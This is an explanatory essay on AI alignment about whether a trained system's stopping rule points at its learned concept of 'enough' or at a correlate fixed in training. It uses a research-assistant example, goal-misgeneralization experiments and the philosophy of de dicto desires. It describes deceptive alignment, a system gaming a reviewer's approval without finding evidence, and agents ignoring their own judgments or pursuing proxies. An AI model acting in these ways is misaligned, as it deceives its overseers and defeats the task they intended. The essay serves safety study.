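# Goals That Point at a Learned Concept of "Enough" and Goals Fixed to What Correlated with It in Training

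## Why a limited goal might depend on a learned idea of enough

An AI system with a limited goal does a job well enough and then stops, whereas one with an open-ended goal keeps looking for ways to do the job better. For example, "Check whether this bridge is safe, and stop once the evidence is good enough" sets a limited goal, while "Make it as certain as possible that this bridge is safe" sets an open-ended one, since there is always one more measurement to take. Some researchers hope that AI systems with limited goals would stay modest even after they became very capable. That hope depends heavily on the idea of "enough", which hardly anyone can define in advance for the jobs that matter. Present-day systems learn some idea of it in training, and the hope depends largely on whether their goals use that idea or something that only correlated with it.

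The usual case for limited goals starts with a problem with maximizing. A system that always picks the plan with the highest score on some measure has a use for more money, more computing power and protection against shutdown, almost whatever the measure is. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, which *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* puts roughly as the claim that an artificial general intelligence would by default seek power, including power over people. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose score reaches a threshold, has less reason to seek these things. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system meant to pursue a series of limited-scope goals that its user supplies. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz arrives at the idea by asking what options remain if neither a slowdown of AI nor a full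 technical solution looks likely to come in time. A more modest motive is that language models with a search tool often search when it does no good. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that these unnecessary searches use extra computation and bring in irrelevant material that leads to false answers.

A limited goal does not guarantee safety. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that a satisficer may build a maximizer if that would achieve its goal. But that concern assumes the system has the intended limit. In some designs, a person specifies the limit. The SatisfIA project, described in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, gives its agents explicit constraints to meet instead of a quantity to maximize. That works for "make ten paperclips", but nobody has a formula for "enough evidence", which depends on the question, the stakes and the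 quality of the sources. Developers therefore use training instead.

### What training leaves in a network

The models behind today's AI systems are neural networks, which is to say very large mathematical functions with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers run a procedure called gradient descent, which takes an example, computes the network's output and scores it with a number called the loss. The loss is high when the output is far from what the developers asked for. Calculus then gives, for every weight at once, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the procedure moves each weight a small step that way. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one round is

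θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

and a training run consists of a huge number of such rounds. Apart from some coarse adjustments, the loss depends on outputs alone. If two quite different internal mechanisms would give the same outputs on every training example, they get the same score.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as the stage when a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other content, and acquires a broad base of information. Post-training then refines the model for use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which gives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. Because pre-training comes first, a model may well have a decent grasp of what people mean by "enough evidence" before anyone has rewarded it for stopping.

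A network's world model is what it has learned about how things are and what follows from what. For example, researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. It never received a picture of a board, yet its internal activity encodes the full state of the board with over 99% accuracy, according to *From Tokens to States* (2026). A concept is smaller than a world model. It is an internal representation that a system uses to sort situations, such as by whether they provide enough evidence. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran on its own model, Claude. While Claude answered four questions about France, researchers replaced its internal pattern for "France" with the pattern for "China". The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. Since the same edit worked for all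 four questions, Claude must have used one shared representation to answer them.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

It is less obvious what it means for a network to have a goal when no programmer gave it one. Some philosophers say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm because this description predicts what it does. Others require an internal representation of the goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation, which had to be present before the action starts, allow for different means, and last throughout the action. In a coding model, they found 122 attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) whose output carries the next step of a task. When they copied that output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same step in the new language up to 96% of the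 time.

So some internal states do behave like goals, but these were steps spelled out in the prompt, and Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps rereading them there. When training has put a goal into the weights, the model has no text to reread. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that there is no established method for finding goals in general.

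Much of the vocabulary for trained-in goals comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Programmers specify the objective used to score the network during training. If the trained network itself searches among possible actions, it uses an objective of its own. Nobody specified that objective, which is whatever training happened to find that performed well. An observer can also infer an objective from behavior, but in that sense even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The useful sense of "goal" is therefore the criterion a system actually uses to choose what to do.

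The same paper gives a toy example of how such a criterion can go wrong. An agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward whenever it reaches a door, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards until the agent enters a maze with a blue door. Redness is a correlate, or proxy, meaning a feature that accompanied the intended one in training but may not accompany it elsewhere.

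Developers train a system on cases that they can collect or simulate, and score, but users almost always bring others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results overstate practical usefulness because the tests miss much of the complexity of real tasks. Greater capability alone also widens the gap, because longer runs and better tools take a system into situations that no training case resembled.

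### The optimistic argument

The hope that a limited goal will survive all this can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. The system learns a concept of enough.
2. As the system grows more capable, it refines the concept, so that the concept sorts cases more accurately by the standard of what people meant.
3. The system's goal refers to that concept, in whatever version the system currently has.
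4. Therefore, as the system grows more capable, it stops closer and closer to where people meant it to stop.

If this is right, developers do not have to foresee every odd case, because the system will come to understand those cases itself. It would become more restrained as it became more capable, which is the opposite of what most people worried about AI expect.

The first premise looks fairly safe for language models, given how much human writing is about when to stop. The second is plausible too, since sorting cases well is a large part of being capable. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) imagines a future system that has automated the work of research engineers, and supposes that it would understand human concepts and intentions at least as well as humans do. A minor objection is that training might distort a concept as well as sharpen it, but suppose that both premises hold.

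They still don't support the third. A system can have an excellent concept of enough in its world model and use it to answer questions and predict what people will say, but choose its actions on some other basis. Kokotajlo makes the same point about intentions generally, that a system that understands what its developers intended need not adopt that as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between "internalization", where training builds its objective into the network's own, and "modeling", where the network only represents that objective as a fact about the world. They also offer human evolution as an analogy, but warn against pressing it too hard. Natural selection favored organisms that spread their genes, and humans ended up caring about food, company and sex, which correlated with spreading genes. To extend the analogy, biologists now understand genetic fitness far better than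 anyone did in 1800, but this understanding has not made them want more of it.

A model can also have a concept that some of its behavior doesn't use. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers' explanation is that continuing a text is a heavily practiced skill that doesn't use the pattern they edited. Stopping might likewise not use a system's concept of "enough", depending on how the system learned to stop.

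*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far of stopping behavior itself. The researchers gave language-model agents questions to answer with a search tool, which they sabotaged so that it returned paragraphs belonging to other questions. After each result, they asked the model, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful or useless. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the results useless 97–100% of the time, but most of the agents kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped to answer on 1 of 292 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of 284 questions right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point, but left to itself it answered only one of them.

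More searching may have helped some of the agents, but a belief that it would help does not explain the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B, which answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering at once. The agents may also not have known that their searches were limited. When the prompt stated the budget, the smaller models did stop, but mostly on their last remaining action, and when Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, the stopping point moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Stopping matched the judgments for every model only when the surrounding software forced an answer after five useless results.

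This is good evidence that an agent can judge accurately and still fail to act on that judgment. It is weaker evidence about trained-in goals, because giving up on a dead source is not quite the same as recognizing that a question is settled, and most of these agents had no special training in when to stop searching. Claude Sonnet 5 also gives some reason for optimism, since its stopping was partly based on the evidence, without any prompting. But *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found that needless searching was more pronounced in reasoning models and deep research systems, so more elaborate systems don't necessarily get better at stopping.

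### A research assistant that has to stop

Suppose that developers train a research assistant to gather enough evidence to answer a question, and then to write the answer. They reward it for stopping at the right point. In every training case, as it happens, four things were true at that point:

- the evidence settled the question
- the assistant had read ten sources
- the budget ran out
- the reviewer was satisfied

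Only the first is what the developers meant by "enough". The other three are plausible correlates. A developer who builds practice questions from bundles of ten documents, pays for ten retrievals and has a reviewer check each result would produce this pattern without noticing. The reward for stopping is the same under all four descriptions. The assistant might also have a good concept of settled evidence from the science and journalism in its pre-training, whichever of the four its goal ended up pointing at.

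An experiment in *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this set-up. The researchers trained a small language model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions for a diagnosis. Ordinary fine-tuning, on examples labeled "terminate" or "continue", produced a model that grew more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, apparently whatever the patient had said. The paper shows this on three sample conversations, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. The researchers then trained on pairs of conversations that were identical except for the last question and answer, which sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis in one conversation and left it below 30% in the other. With this training, the model's tendency to stop jumped when the decisive information came in. Tested on whether to stop or continue in such pairs, it was right 85%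 of the time, compared with 57% for the untrained model.

Liu and colleagues could build the pairs because they had a separate way to measure "enough". At every point in every conversation, they measured how often another model reached the right diagnosis from what the patient had said so far. The research assistant's developers have no such measure, only the ten sources, the budget and the reviewer.

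## Two ways a trained system can hold a limit

Suppose the research assistant has finished training and stopped where its developers wanted on every practice question. Several rules could have produced that record. To write them down, let s be the situation at a given moment, meaning the question, the sources read so far, the remaining budget and whatever the reviewer has said. Let E_t(s) be the assistant's judgment at time t of how far that situation counts as enough, on a scale from 0 to 1. The subscript t is needed because the judgment can change. The same ten documents might score lower a year later, after the assistant has learned more about what makes a document trustworthy.

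A concept-pointing goal consults the current judgment, with θ as a threshold:

stop when E_t(s) ≥ θ

A snapshot goal uses a copy of the judgment as it stood at one time, say when the goal formed, and ignores later improvements:

stop when E_0(s) ≥ θ

A correlate-fixed goal doesn't consult a judgment of enough at all:

stop when φ(s) ≥ k

Here φ is a feature of the situation, such as the number of sources read, and k is a level of that feature, such as ten. Training fixed both, and nothing the assistant learns afterwards changes them.

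These formulas describe which internal changes would move the stopping point, though we shouldn't expect to find them written in a network's weights. A goal can hold a limit in two ways, by using the current version of the system's concept or by using something that no longer changes. Snapshot and correlate-fixed goals both use something that no longer changes. The snapshot preserves a fair attempt at the intended concept, while the correlate-fixed goal preserves something that merely accompanied it in training.

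Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on a claim, each independent source in its favor doubles the odds that it is true, and θ is 0.999. After ten sources the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability just over 0.999, so the assistant stops. Now suppose that seven of the ten turn out to copy a single report. Those seven count as one, which leaves four independent sources, odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of about 0.94. An assistant that knows copies add nothing, and whose goal depends on that knowledge, continues until it has found six more independent sources, while an assistant whose goal is to read ten sources stops at ten.

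A snapshot assistant's behavior depends on what its old concept contained. If E_0 already allowed for copying, the discovery is a new fact about s, so the score drops and the assistant keeps reading. If E_0 treated every document as independent, the assistant stops at ten, even if it has since learned that copies are worthless. A snapshot goal therefore still responds to new facts about a case, but not to what the system later learns about which facts matter.

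### The research assistant in five new cases

All four candidate goals fitted the practice questions equally well, but they lead to different behavior in new cases. The table shows how many sources the assistant would read under each goal. Except where a row differs, users now allow fifty sources, a question takes ten independent sources to settle, and the reviewer is satisfied only when the evidence settles it. The column for settled evidence assumes that the goal points at the learned concept and that the concept is a good one.

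| New case | Evidence settles the question | Ten sources read | Budget used up | Reviewer satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong sources settle the question | 2 | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| The question needs forty weak sources | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| The budget is 10,000 sources | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| The reviewer is easily impressed and accepts after three | 10 | 10 | 50 | 3 |
| Seven of the first ten sources copy one report, and the reviewer doesn't notice | 16 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

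A system with the ten-source goal gives bad answers in some of these cases, but its goal is very modest. On the easy question, it consults eight more sources than it needs. On the hard one, if forty equally weak sources would just reach the threshold, it stops when the odds are between 5 and 6 to 1. But it has no reason to seek an eleventh source, or the money to pay for one. Someone whose only worry was that AI systems would grab resources might prefer this goal to the intended one. A correlate-fixed goal can therefore be harmless in one respect and useless in another, and it matters a great deal which correlate training settled on.

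The budget goal is the worrying one, because it has no limit of its own. In the notation above, φ is the share of the budget spent and k is 1, so the assistant stops only when it has used up the budget other people set. It looked restrained with a budget of ten, but it reads 10,000 when the budget is 10,000, and without a budget it never stops. Some of the smaller models in Zhang and colleagues' sabotaged-search experiment behaved a little like this.

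A worse possibility is an assistant that wants to read as much as possible and stops only because the money runs out. It has a strong reason to want a bigger budget, while an assistant that wants to use up its budget has no particular reason to want more. As long as the cap holds, their behavior looks the same from outside, because both read exactly as many sources as the users pay for.

The reviewer column matches the intended one whenever the reviewer is good, so this correlate is easy to miss. But the assistant can satisfy the reviewer without finding evidence, and the better it understands the reviewer, the more ways it will know to do that.

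The first column shows that refining a concept of enough can raise the amount of evidence sought as well as lower it, which the optimistic argument tends to obscure. An assistant that learns that an entry in an official register is as strong as evidence from five ordinary documents will stop sooner on some questions. If it learns that newspapers often reprint the same agency report, it will read more on others. Human experts often find a question harder than beginners do for the same sort of reason. If the optimistic argument works, the stopping point will become more accurate, but the system may not seek steadily less evidence.

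In an extreme case, an assistant might keep thinking of new ways it could be wrong, so that its judgment never reached 0.999 on anything. A goal that points at the learned concept of "enough" would then have no practical limit either. It would be odd to call that change a refinement, though, since people who ask for enough evidence are not asking the assistant to remove every conceivable doubt. The hope depends on the concept moving closer to what people meant, not just becoming more elaborate.

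### Internalization, modeling and pointers

The distinction comes mostly from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who credit part of it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They distinguish internalization from modeling partly by how information about the objective reaches the network. Gradient descent puts an internalized objective into the network, whereas the network can learn a modeled one from its inputs, as it would any other fact.

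From this they derive three kinds of system, all of which could do well in training. An internally aligned system has the right objective built in. A corrigibly aligned system has a model of the right objective and a goal that training has modified to "point to" that model. A deceptively aligned system has the same model but a different goal, and does what training rewards so that training won't change its real goal. How likely training is to produce such a system is a separate dispute. "Corrigible" usually describes a system that tolerates or assists correction by its programmers. Here it means only that the system follows its best model of the training objective, which may not be what the programmers had in mind.

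For stopping rules, corrigible alignment corresponds to a goal that points at the right concept. Internal alignment is closer to a very good snapshot of that concept. Hubinger and colleagues note that an internally aligned system would have no incentive to change its objective when it got more information about the training objective. This matters little under their definition, because the built-in objective already agrees with the training objective in a wide range of situations. A developer can't assume such agreement, since a snapshot of "enough evidence" taken halfway through training keeps whatever was wrong with the concept at the time.

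In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger explained the three kinds of system with a comparison borrowed from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. In the comparison, the Christian God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do what the Bible asks, so he studies it closely to learn what that is. Blaise Pascal, who argued that belief in God was a prudent bet, follows it to stay out of hell and would rather be doing something else. An observer who sees only their good behavior can't tell them apart. If a scholar showed that everyone had misread a passage, Luther would change his behavior because he wants to follow the text. Pascal would change his too, for as long as hell seemed a serious risk.

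The talk also gives some idea of what pointing might look like inside a network. Take an agent that learns to collect gold coins in a video game. Early on, it might learn a crude coin detector and use it to choose actions. Meanwhile, its world model develops a much better understanding of coins, which it needs for planning. Training could then discard the crude detector and have the agent use the world model's understanding to decide what to pursue. When an audience member asked whether this could happen gradually, Hubinger said he thought it would, with a new circuit replacing the old detectors as it proved more useful. If so, there should be many systems in between. A research assistant partway through this change would both weigh the evidence and count the sources, so a better concept of enough would move its stopping point only part of the way to where that concept would put it.

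### When the pointer has the wrong target

If Luther's copy of the Bible were corrupt, studying it carefully would make things worse, because he would follow its errors more exactly. Hubinger makes a similar point about AI systems in *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, a short follow-up to the 2019 paper. The 2019 paper mostly treated pointing as a form of success. The follow-up observes that a pointer can also aim at a proxy that only sometimes agrees with the training objective, and calls this "corrigible pseudo-alignment". Hubinger considers getting the pointer exactly right a delicate task.

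*How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses a duckling to illustrate the problem. A duckling has something like a pointer to the first thing it sees after hatching, rather than a built-in picture of its mother, and it fills in the details by looking. This works well unless the first thing it sees is a human, in which case learning more about that human won't help. A trained system has many such pointers available, and the talk lists a few that would be hard to tell apart in training, such as whatever a certain person says, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever the head of the company says.

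So whether a goal points or stays fixed is one matter, and whether it has the right target is another. For the research assistant, the combinations come out like this:

| | Right target | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| **Pointing** | Stops when the evidence settles the question, by its current understanding of evidence. Learning more brings it closer to what the developers meant. | Stops when the reviewer would accept the answer, by its current understanding of the reviewer. Learning more makes it better at getting accepted. |
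| **Fixed** | Stops when the evidence meets the standard it had when the goal formed. Learning more about evidence doesn't change the standard. | Stops at ten sources. Learning more doesn't change the number. |

The top right cell is arguably worse than either of the bottom ones. An assistant stuck on ten sources makes the same mistakes every year, and its developers can learn to expect them. An assistant whose goal points at the reviewer's approval gets better at winning it as it learns more about the reviewer, which may look like progress for quite a while. Training could also easily produce this goal, since developers often reward the reviewer's verdict. The optimistic argument therefore requires the top left cell, and evidence that a system's goal responds to a changing concept is not yet evidence that the system belongs there.

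A commenter on *More variations on pseudo-alignment* raised a more basic objection, that "point to" is vague. In a model made of 10 billion bits, flipping a particular 100 might leave it just as capable but pursuing something very different. Those 100 bits might be an address that tells the rest of the model which concept to pursue, but they could equally be a compact goal that training wrote in directly. The commenter is right that finding a small, swappable piece of a network wouldn't settle this. But the stopping rules suggest a way to make the phrase precise. If changing only the system's concept of enough moves its stopping point, the goal points to that concept in the sense that matters here, wherever the bits are.

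This test is much like Anthropic's edit to the concept of France. It gives the word "point" a meaning that an experiment could check, though it would not show whether the goal is pure or mixed, or whether the concept is a good one.

### Wanting what is right, whatever that turns out to be

Philosophers draw a similar distinction about people. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, introduces it with W. V. Quine's example "I want a sloop" (a kind of sailing boat). On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), there is a particular sloop that I want. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), I want to have a sloop, but none in particular. Lillehammer points out that the concept of a sloop is part of the content of the *de dicto* want, so someone without the concept arguably couldn't have that want, though they could have the *de re* one. An assistant that wants enough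 evidence, whatever that turns out to be, has a *de dicto* want, while wanting ten sources is more like wanting a particular boat.

Michael Smith relies heavily on this distinction in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith noticed that when good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. For example, someone who has always voted for the libertarians loses an argument with a friend, concludes that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and now wants to vote for them. Some philosophers, called externalists, hold that a moral judgment motivates only in combination with a separate desire, so they need to identify a desire that explains this change. A standing desire to do whatever is right would explain it. As Lillehammer points out, the voter's old desire to vote libertarian would not, because it could persist alongside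 the new judgment that voting libertarian is wrong.

This part of the argument applies fairly directly to AI systems and doesn't depend on any view about morality. An assistant that has learned that ten sources are often too few, but still wants to read ten, is like the voter whose desire stayed the same after their judgment changed. If the assistant instead wanted to read enough sources, a change in its concept of "enough" would change how many it read.

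Smith, however, thinks the externalist's explanation implies that good people have a moral flaw. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If he saves his wife only because he wants to do the right thing, and saving her happens to be right, he has "one thought too many". Good people care directly about their families, honesty, justice and so on. Smith says that someone who cares about these things only because he wants to do what is right has made a fetish of morality. Smith himself thinks no extra desire is needed, because a practically rational person who judges something right is thereby motivated to do it.

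Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, gives a good reply with the example of Haley, who wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Nobody would call this a vice. It also wouldn't obviously be better for her to value, for their own sake, the features that make food healthy, since those features depend on circumstances. Leafy vegetables rich in vitamin K are good for most people, but doctors advise patients on the blood thinner warfarin against them. A fixed desire for vitamin K would serve Haley well only until a doctor prescribed her warfarin. Lillehammer gives another good reply with a moral case, in which a woman at a party is tired of her husband and tempted by someone else. At that moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she cares about doing right, so she goes home. It seems strange to count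 that against her.

The charge of fetishism matters much less for an AI system than for a person, because developers mostly want to know whether the system will stop in the right place. An assistant with one thought too many would be much better than one that read 10,000 sources. Smith's positive view is more interesting. If it held for AI systems, a good concept of enough would be all that a rational system needed, which would supply the missing third premise of the optimistic argument. The agents that judged their search results useless and went on searching suggest that it doesn't hold. Smith could reply that these agents were practically irrational, which may well be true, but developers would still have to fix the problem.

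Smith's critics also point to a weakness in *de dicto* goals. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whose view Bosco summarizes, worries about people who sincerely pursue the good with a badly mistaken idea of what it is. The same worry applies to an assistant whose goal points at a learned concept, if that concept is wrong. If the assistant also cared directly about particular things, such as checking where a quotation came from, that might limit the damage.

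One proposal combines the two. James Dreier, whom Bosco also discusses, describes a person with a second-order desire to desire whatever is right. This produces ordinary desires for particular things, which, once formed, do not depend on it. The equivalent in an AI system might be a snapshot that the system replaces from time to time as its concept improves. Between replacements it would behave like any other snapshot, so much would depend on how often the replacements happened and what triggered them.

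### Why a system might fix its beliefs and not its goals

A concept-pointing goal also offers a partial answer to a well-known argument for pessimism about AI alignment. The argument, often associated with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that a capable system tends to notice and correct its false beliefs but has no such tendency to correct a mistaken goal. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares puts this in terms of an "attractor well", a state that a system tends to slide into from many starting points. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully because a simple logical structure underlies them all. That structure doesn't determine the system's goal, and Soares sees no comparably strong force that would pull the goal toward what the developers wanted.

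Soares recommends giving the first very powerful AI systems simple, limited goals, but doubts whether anyone can. In a test case Soares takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a system must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cell but not the molecule, and then do nothing else. Copying the strawberry requires great capability, and doing nothing else requires a limit that still works at that level of capability. Soares expects that the restraints developers train into weaker systems would mostly fail as the systems become more capable.

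*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the AI company Goodfire, explains the difference between beliefs and goals. Suppose a quirk in the training data has led a model to expect answers to logarithm problems to start with the digit 2. Eventually this expectation leads to an answer that contradicts another result, or a program that poorly simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The model traces the error to the expectation and stops relying on it. No trainer has to intervene, because the expectation interfered with the model's own goal of making the program work.

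Flawed training might teach another model to value being nice, or at least seeming nice, and also to value making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice the second desire and even come to dislike it. But wrong values don't stop a program from running, as a coding error can, so the model can judge the desire only by other things it wants, and it might as easily decide to drop the niceness.

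The ten-source assistant fits this pattern. On the question that needs forty sources, it could correctly estimate that its answer has about a 15% chance of being wrong and still stop, because it has met its goal.

A concept-pointing assistant can learn from the same kind of failure. If answers it considered settled keep turning out to be false, then its judgment E_t was too generous. It had a false belief about how much a given body of evidence supports, which a capable system tends to correct. Since the goal depends on this judgment, the correction also moves the stopping point. Let E*(s) be how far a situation s counts as enough by the standard of what people meant. As the assistant learns, the gap between E_t and E* should shrink, while the gap between E_0 and E* stays the same and may matter more as the assistant meets stranger cases.

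This takes some of the force out of the pessimistic argument, but by no means all of it. The choice of target is still a free parameter, because no discovery about the world will show an assistant that wants a satisfied reviewer that it should have wanted good evidence. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* concedes that a model might want to value what its trainers want it to value, which would be a kind of pointer, but argues that someone first has to get that desire into the model, cleanly enough for it to dominate. That seems right. With a pointer, training has to get exactly right only a reference to the correct concept, rather than a full account of enough. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares also discusses how a system could learn what to value and lists difficulties in learning this from labeled examples.

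Not everyone accepts the pessimistic premise. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion but also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision an AI system has. Supervision clearly matters in this example, since an assistant that is never told whether its answers were right has little to correct its judgment with, however its goal is built.

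Another difficulty is that "enough" is only partly a factual concept. The assistant can find out how likely an answer is to be wrong after ten sources, but how much risk of error is acceptable depends on the stakes and on what the people involved want. The threshold θ largely represents that acceptable risk. The assistant could learn about people's preferences too, but it will usually get much clearer feedback about stopping too early than about stopping too late. If an inspector approves a bridge too soon, the bridge may fall down. If the inspector spends an unnecessary extra year taking measurements, nothing that happens to the bridge will reveal the mistake, and the inspector will learn of it only if somebody complains.

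## Why good behavior in training does not show which goal was learned

One research assistant's goal is to read until the evidence is settled, and another's is to read ten sources. Both get full marks on the training questions, so gradient descent has nothing to correct in either. More questions of the same kind wouldn't change that.

Training still produces one goal or the other, or some mixture. The outcome may depend on the network's starting weights or on how easy each goal is to learn, but the reward can't determine it. For the reward to favor one goal, developers need a distinguishing situation, meaning a case in which the intended goal and the correlate lead to different actions. The question that two strong sources settle is one example, but it helps only if the developers penalize unnecessary reading.

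Training data can contain enough information to identify what is being rewarded without ensuring that the agent adopts it as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns rewards when a lamp is on. The only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, and the light comes on ten seconds later. A clever agent could work out from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is pressing the button will both press it as often as they can, so they earn the same reward. The agent could therefore keep the wrong goal even if its world model correctly represented the source of the reward.

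### How the correction shrinks

Suppose that a share α of the practice questions are distinguishing situations, and that the ten-source assistant loses an average reward of C on each of them, compared with an assistant that has the intended goal. On all the other questions the two get the same reward. The gap between their average rewards is then

(1 − α) × 0 + α × C = αC

The same is true of the weight updates. Each update averages over many questions, and only a share α of them push the weights away from counting sources. If C is 1, the ten-source assistant scores zero on a distinguishing question and full marks on the rest, which gives the following numbers.

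| Share of distinguishing questions | Average score of the ten-source assistant | Distinguishing questions in 10,000 | Chance that a batch of 100 contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 1 | 99% |
| None | 1 | 0 | 100% |

If only 0.1% of training cases count against the ten-source goal, nine batches in ten contain none. Scoring mistakes also start to matter. If the reviewer wrongly marks down one correct stop in a hundred, the assistant gets about ten mistaken corrections for every useful one. The useful corrections all push in the same direction, while random mistakes mostly cancel out, so a long enough training run might still fix the goal. But developers tend to stop training when the score looks good, as 0.999 would.

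### The coin and the partner

Trained agents do fail in this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The levels varied widely in layout, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles well.

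This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. To meet Langosco and colleagues' behavioral test for it, the agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its movements must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the workings of a device without one.

The variety in the training layouts didn't prevent the failure, because the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin, and doing so in more levels helped further.

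An agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, which makes the size of the original failure easy to misjudge. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a policy to which the coin was invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a little influence on it.

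Neither result shows whether the agent lacked a concept of the coin or had one that its goal didn't use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might fail to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. The phrase "the agent's goal" may also be too simple, because the part of their network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxies.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had not favored color over shape, so the preference must have come from another part of the training process.

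Researchers trained an agent to collect keys and use them to open chests, with a reward for each chest opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful and the agent never needed to learn when it had enough. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

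*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order, which it didn't know at the start. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order, which spared it a lot of trial and error. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and lost more and more reward, even though it could observe its own reward and would have done better by moving at random.

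This agent could observe its losses, so it had the evidence it needed to change course. But no training procedure was changing its weights in response, and learning to follow a good partner had apparently not taught it what to do when following went badly. By contrast, when the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count that as a failure of capability rather than of goals, since the agent was no longer doing anything coherent.

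Two of their other examples are closer to the problem of limits. In one, an agent learned to chop down trees that grow back faster when more of them are left. At first it chopped so badly that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly everything, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to hold back. The agent's growing ability created a situation it had never experienced, in which the possible goals led to different behavior. It recovered only because a few trees still grew back and it was still learning. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the trees never returned.

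The other example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then did some arithmetic. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values. This closely resembles the ten-source assistant's behavior on an easy question, but Gopher picked up the pattern from a prompt rather than from changes to its weights.

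### Choosing training levels by regret

If distinguishing situations are rare, an obvious remedy is to find them and train on them more often. The difficulty is that developers usually don't know which correlate to look for. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find these situations without knowing the correlate. It depends on regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. For a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) in a level ℓ, with V as the average reward,

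regret(π, ℓ) = max V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ)

where the maximum is over all possible policies π′.

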